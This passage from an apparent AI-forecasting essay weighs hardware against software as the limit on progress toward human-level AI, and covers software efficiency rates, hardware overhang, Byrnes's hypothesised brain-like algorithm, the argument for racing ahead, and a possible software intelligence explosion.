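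However, the transformer was also a change of design, so the historical trend already includes one discovery of the kind that Byrnes says can't be predicted from it. If researchers keep making similar discoveries, the trend will include those too. His algorithm would just be an unusually large advance, since the thousandfold saving he expects equals more than six years of progress at threefold a year.

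The transformer is less encouraging for his idea that a small team could recognize the right algorithm on about ten chips. In small experiments it was only several times better than an LSTM, and most of its advantage appeared at sizes that only a well-funded lab could afford. A brain-like algorithm might behave differently, but researchers could also try it, see a modest improvement and move on.

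Progress on a new design may be faster at first than its long-run average. GoogLeNet brought a 4.3-fold gain in the two years after AlexNet, or 2.1-fold a year. Over the next five years, the gain averaged 1.6-fold a year. A forecaster who gives Byrnes's view some weight should allow for similarly fast progress just after a new design is discovered.

### The number to enter

For systems like today's, a factor of three a year is still a reasonable central estimate for A. The small-scale experiments and the corrected historical estimates point to about two. The high end is harder to set. Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold gains a year inside companies. If the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic applied fully to its methods, a factor of three a year would become nine, because two years of gains would fit into one. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the true figure for the next few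 years lies between two and nine, and it is more likely to be near the bottom of that range.

The table shows how long the wait would be if human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as the largest run so far. In the middle column, physical compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. In the last column, budgets stop rising, and physical compute grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year as chips get cheaper.

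| Yearly gain from methods | Wait if budgets keep rising | Wait if budgets stop rising |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 3 | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 9 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |

Uncertainty about software changes the wait by only a year and a half while budgets are rising, but by four years once they stop rising. The waits in the last column are probably too short, because slower growth in compute should also slow the software gains that depend on scale. If holding compute flat reduces software progress in the same proportion as in Davidson's invented example, the rate falls from a factor of three a year to about 2.3, and the wait in the middle row rises from 4.8 years to 5.9.

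These figures also leave out most of the gain from reasoning training, which hardly changes the base model's loss. A forecaster who defines R by what a finished system can do should therefore put more weight on the upper half of the range. A forecaster who takes the growth rate from a capability index has already counted that gain and shouldn't add it again.

Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm should be kept out of the yearly factor and given its own estimate of R and its own probability of discovery in each year. Raising that factor from three to four to account for a 20% chance of the algorithm would assume a steady saving each year, whereas the algorithm might save nothing for an unknown time and then a very large amount.

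## Allowing for software that arrives later than the hardware

If researchers take twenty years to find the right algorithm, chips will keep improving while they look. The delay would affect both when human-level AI arrives and what happens when it does. How likely such a delay is depends partly on what holds AI back, which is an old dispute.

### McCarthy and Moravec

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought the field was short of ideas. He wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He took heavy computation as a sign that a program's designers didn't understand the task. Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation as he thought chess required, which he attributed to its designers not understanding how people break a position into parts. Most researchers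 believed that human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, so he thought its date couldn't be predicted.

Moravec thought that computer power determined how fast AI progressed. In the late 1970s, AI researchers typically used machines that ran about a million instructions per second, a hundred-millionth of what he thought was needed to match the brain. If computer power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take 40 years.

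Moravec cited the field's slow decades as evidence. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at only about a million instructions per second, because money was short and more groups were sharing it. After 1990 that speed doubled every year, and programs began to read print and recognize speech. Faster machines also changed which programs worked best. Careful hand-tuning gave the best results on slow machines, but at 100 million instructions per second, programs that adjusted themselves to examples outperformed those tuned by hand.

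The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that these examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided vision and speech because those fields seemed to need fast computers. They worked instead on problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, which a faster chip would not increase. Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, funders should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

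Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 1e8 instructions per second and double in power every year. AI needs 1e14 instructions per second, so the hardware is ready in year 20. If the funder kept only ten researchers and gave each a $10 million machine, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", though he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. Hanson answered that the model lacked a formula for how fast a given number of people and computers make discoveries.

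The systems that have worked since then mostly support Moravec's view, because learning programs overtook handwritten ones once people had enough compute to train them. But this is also consistent with McCarthy's view. People may be using so much compute because nobody has found the program he had in mind, and repeated failure to find it can't prove that it doesn't exist.

### Why compute gives only an earliest date

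Grace (2015) calculated that enough computing to match a brain, by Moravec's estimate, cost about $3 an hour in 2015. It had been cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour since about 2009, but it could not replace one because nobody had the software.

Human-level AI arrives when both the hardware and the software are ready, so its date is the later of the two. Suppose the hardware will be ready in 2032, and the software is equally likely to be ready in 2028, 2034 or 2040. The AI then arrives in 2032, 2034 or 2040, which averages to about 2035. That is later than the average date for the hardware (2032) or the software (2034), because software finished in 2028 can't be used until 2032, and software finished after 2032 delays the AI.

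Unlike Moravec's estimate, an estimate of training compute already allows for part of the work of producing the software. The hardware date is a minimum only for the assumed requirement, R, and a better program could lower R and make that date earlier.

Kurzweil also accepted that hardware wasn't enough. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay published by Edge, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing a dollar buys was doubling about every year. At those rates, 30 years would make programmers 32 times as productive and let a dollar buy about a billion times as much computing. He expected researchers to close the gap by copying the brain's methods, and thought that detailed models of all its regions within 30 years was a conservative forecast. Neuroscientists have had trouble modeling a worm with 302 neurons, which suggests the forecast was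 not conservative.

### Early software and late software

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular argument that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The argument assumed that computing power to match the brain would be cheap within several decades, and that the software would probably follow within another two decades.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) doubted that software would reliably follow hardware. He noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and that 20 times as many people worked in computer science, yet AI had improved far less. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

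Their main argument is about what happens next.

1. An AI can do more with more hardware, because it can run faster, run as a larger system or run as more copies.
2. If the software is easy, somebody builds human-level AI as soon as they can afford the hardware. It takes up most of a very expensive machine, which leaves little room for copies. From then on, AI can grow only about as fast as the hardware does.
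3. If the software is hard, hardware passes the required level and keeps improving while researchers are stuck.
4. When they finally succeed, they can run a great many copies at once, or much faster ones.

Change is therefore gradual if the software arrives early and sudden if it arrives late. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to make a coherent case for an arrival that is both late and gradual.

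The second step is out of date because it considers only the compute needed to run the AI. Training now takes so much more compute that the machines used for it could run 100,000 copies or more as soon as training ends, so early software no longer ensures a gradual start. Late software would still mean more copies at the start than early software, because a delay would add to the number the training machines could already run.

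### How large the overhang would be

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of existing hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. That hardware may already be in use for other work, such as selecting advertisements or running weaker AI.

The number of human-speed minds that a collection of chips can run is

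chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ running compute.

A million chips of 1e15 FLOP/s each supply 1e21 FLOP/s. One company could realistically have that many, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The table uses two growth rates to project the total after a five-year delay. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so the same money would buy 1.49^5, or 7.3 times as much. Epoch AI also found that the capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, it would be 98 times larger.

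| Running compute (FLOP/s) | Minds on a million chips | After five years, same budget | After five years, growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 10 million | 73 million | 980 million |
| 1e15 | 1 million | 7.3 million | 98 million |
| 1e17 | 10,000 | 73,000 | 980,000 |
| 1e21 | 1 | 7 | 98 |

A mind that works 168 hours a week does the work of about four people with 40-hour jobs, so a million copies would do the work of more than four million employees. This assumes that the copies share stored knowledge, because otherwise the hardware could run out of memory long before it runs out of processing power.

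The last column is probably too high. To get 98 times the compute from chips that provide 7.3 times as much compute per dollar, buyers would have to spend 13 times as much. Investment in AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output, and investors would be unlikely to increase it that much if the software still didn't work well. But uncertainty about how much compute the software needs to run matters much more than the delay. If it needs 1e14 FLOP/s, there is a huge overhang even without a delay, while if it needs 1e21, there is hardly any overhang even after five years.

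### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

The algorithm that Byrnes expects would produce an especially large overhang, because it would need little compute and nobody has found it yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guessed in June 2025 that it was "probably 5 to 25 years" away (2030 to 2050), and stressed that nobody knows. He thinks five years could be enough because language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though their makers had to build large data centers and train many specialists. If chips kept improving by 49% a year until 2050, the end of his range, a dollar would then buy about 21,000 times as much compute as in 2025.

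His most unusual claim is about how little work would remain once a system based on the algorithm first does anything that looks like a step toward human-level AI. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, to take 0 to 30 more person-years (30 would be 15 people working for two years). By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* forecasts millions of person-years for the same step. He expects it to take two years or less, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

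Byrnes expects this mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. He also argues that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, while his algorithm would have to work nearly everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. By the time it did useful intellectual work, it would already have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of. A slow rise, he argues, would need a specific bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort. If researchers got stuck on details, he says, they could consult some 100,000 papers about the brain.

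Hardware wouldn't cause a delay either. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025. If each mind needs 1e14 FLOP/s, that is enough to run 160 million minds.

A commenter under the post argued in detail for a slower path. Researchers will probably build weak versions of the algorithm first, combine them with language models and train them on human text too, because this gives useful results sooner. They will also use big clusters before they learn to be efficient. The commenter expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much larger machine more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from good amateur to world champion. Based on AlphaGo Zero's training, the commenter estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times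 more compute.

The commenter is probably right about the order of events, since chess programs, Go programs and language models were all useful for years while still worse than experts. Whether the path would be slow depends on how much spare hardware there is. If the first version trains on ten H100s, as Byrnes expects, 300 times as much compute would take only 3,000 chips, which a large company could supply immediately. If it instead takes 6e25 FLOP, as the commenter's guess of a thousandfold inefficiency implies, 300 times as much is 1.8e28 FLOP, over seven times the highest estimate for a training run so far. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the wait would be about 15 months, so even the slower path could be quick by most standards.

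We can turn Byrnes's dates into a yearly chance for use in a forecast. If his "probably" means a 70% chance, spread evenly from 2030 to 2050, that is 3.5% a year. Someone who thinks his whole picture has a 20% chance of being right would use 0.7% a year, or 14% over the period.

### Whether overhangs happen

Software progress depends more on hardware than the argument implies. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips, and transformers had only a modest advantage until labs could train large ones. Cheaper hardware lets people test more ideas, so software shouldn't fall decades behind unless it needs an idea that nobody has thought of yet.

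In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts describes a search through several hundred graphs for historical cases where an outside event halted a technology, its most important input kept improving, and progress jumped when the pause ended. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

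This is good evidence against expecting a large jump after a temporary ban on AI, which was the question AI Impacts had in mind. It is weaker evidence about late discoveries, because the search excluded pauses with technical causes, which look more like waiting for an undiscovered algorithm. Progress after such pauses can be fast. Optical cables stalled between their third and fourth generations because engineers needed three improvements at once. When they had all three, capacity quickly caught up with its old trend but didn't leap far beyond it. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts after new designs.

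One reader replied to AI Impacts that AI may be different because compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses the leading systems. That was true when demand for video games and office computers funded better chips. It is less true now that AI is one of the main markets for chips, because if AI disappointed for a long time, hardware progress would slow too.

The leading companies don't have much unused hardware of their own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have over 80% within five years. Taking over everyone else's chips would therefore give them at most about ten times as much compute for the methods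 they already use, and that factor is shrinking. But a program that needed a thousand times less compute could run on all the chips that now run language models, so heavy use of hardware today doesn't prevent an overhang of that kind.

### Racing to use up the hardware

Some people who worry about AI have argued that developers should advance it as fast as possible to avoid an overhang. They reason that if the smartest systems always need a large share of the world's chips, no single breakthrough can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument in 2023.

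On their book's website, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject this argument. They expect intelligence to have thresholds, like the one our ancestors crossed between chimpanzee and human levels in a short time by evolutionary standards. An AI that fills much of the world's hardware might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and then a thousand faster AIs could follow. They also point out that a lot of hardware becomes free when training ends. Above all, they think nobody is close to knowing how to make AI care about what its designers want, and that building stronger systems sooner doesn't solve this.

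Their point about training hardware is hard to answer, because it means that racing produces an overhang with every new model. Successful AI also attracts money that pays for more chips, whereas the argument for racing assumes that the race doesn't affect the chip supply. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which they take as proof that the argument was an excuse. His motives don't affect whether the argument was sound, but the extra chips make any later overhang larger.

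The argument is weaker because, at present, the pace of hardware growth depends on what AI companies do, and running a system takes much less compute than training it.

### Faster software on the same chips

Software progress might also speed up without new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which would improve the software further. But good ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Forethought's researchers think past data probably meet this condition, though they say software progress is very hard to measure.

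The main objection is that AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. Economists often describe such a limit with a formula like

speed = (0.5 × L^(−0.2) + 0.5 × K^(−0.2))^(−5),

where L is the amount of research labor and K the compute for experiments, both relative to today. With a thousand times more labor and the same compute, research goes about 10 times faster. With unlimited labor, it goes 32 times faster, close to the ceiling of about 30 that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives for this case. That is a real limit, but at 30 times the present speed, a year's progress takes 12 days. Training runs that last for months could be a tighter constraint, unless the researchers find ways to shorten them.

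A hardware overhang would make this acceleration stronger, because the extra chips could run more researchers and more experiments.

### Signs to watch in 2026

A forecaster can look for evidence of whether hardware or software is holding AI back.

| What to check | If software is the limit | If hardware is the limit | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for AI chips | Falls | Rises | Up about 30% by May |
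| Leading labs' spending on compute | Levels off | Grows quickly | Up 4 times a year at Anthropic, 3 times at OpenAI |
| Larger runs of known methods | Bring little improvement | Bring steady improvement | Models improved quickly, but labs changed their methods too |
| Small teams with new ideas | Overtake the leaders | Fall behind | Magic matched a leading open model cheaply, but the best models still come from large companies |
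| Missing abilities | Stay missing as compute grows | Appear as compute grows | Planning has improved; lasting learning after training has not appeared |

The first two rows are the clearest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Companies don't bid up the price of chips like this unless they expect to use them well. OpenAI's researchers have also been doubling their spending on coding agents roughly every month, so their work is probably becoming limited less by human labor and more by compute. The pretraining losses published in 2026 don't help much, because outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

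Hardware seems to limit language models more than software does in most respects, with continual learning the main exception. McCarthy would have said that companies need so many chips because they lack understanding, and the table is consistent with that view.

The table would also give little warning of Byrnes's algorithm. He expects it to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it matters, with a few good benchmark results and some niche uses, much as probabilistic programming does now. The best early sign would be a small system that learned several unrelated skills without relying on a language model, from about as much experience as a person needs. AXIOM did something like this in simple games, but only with assumptions its designers built in.
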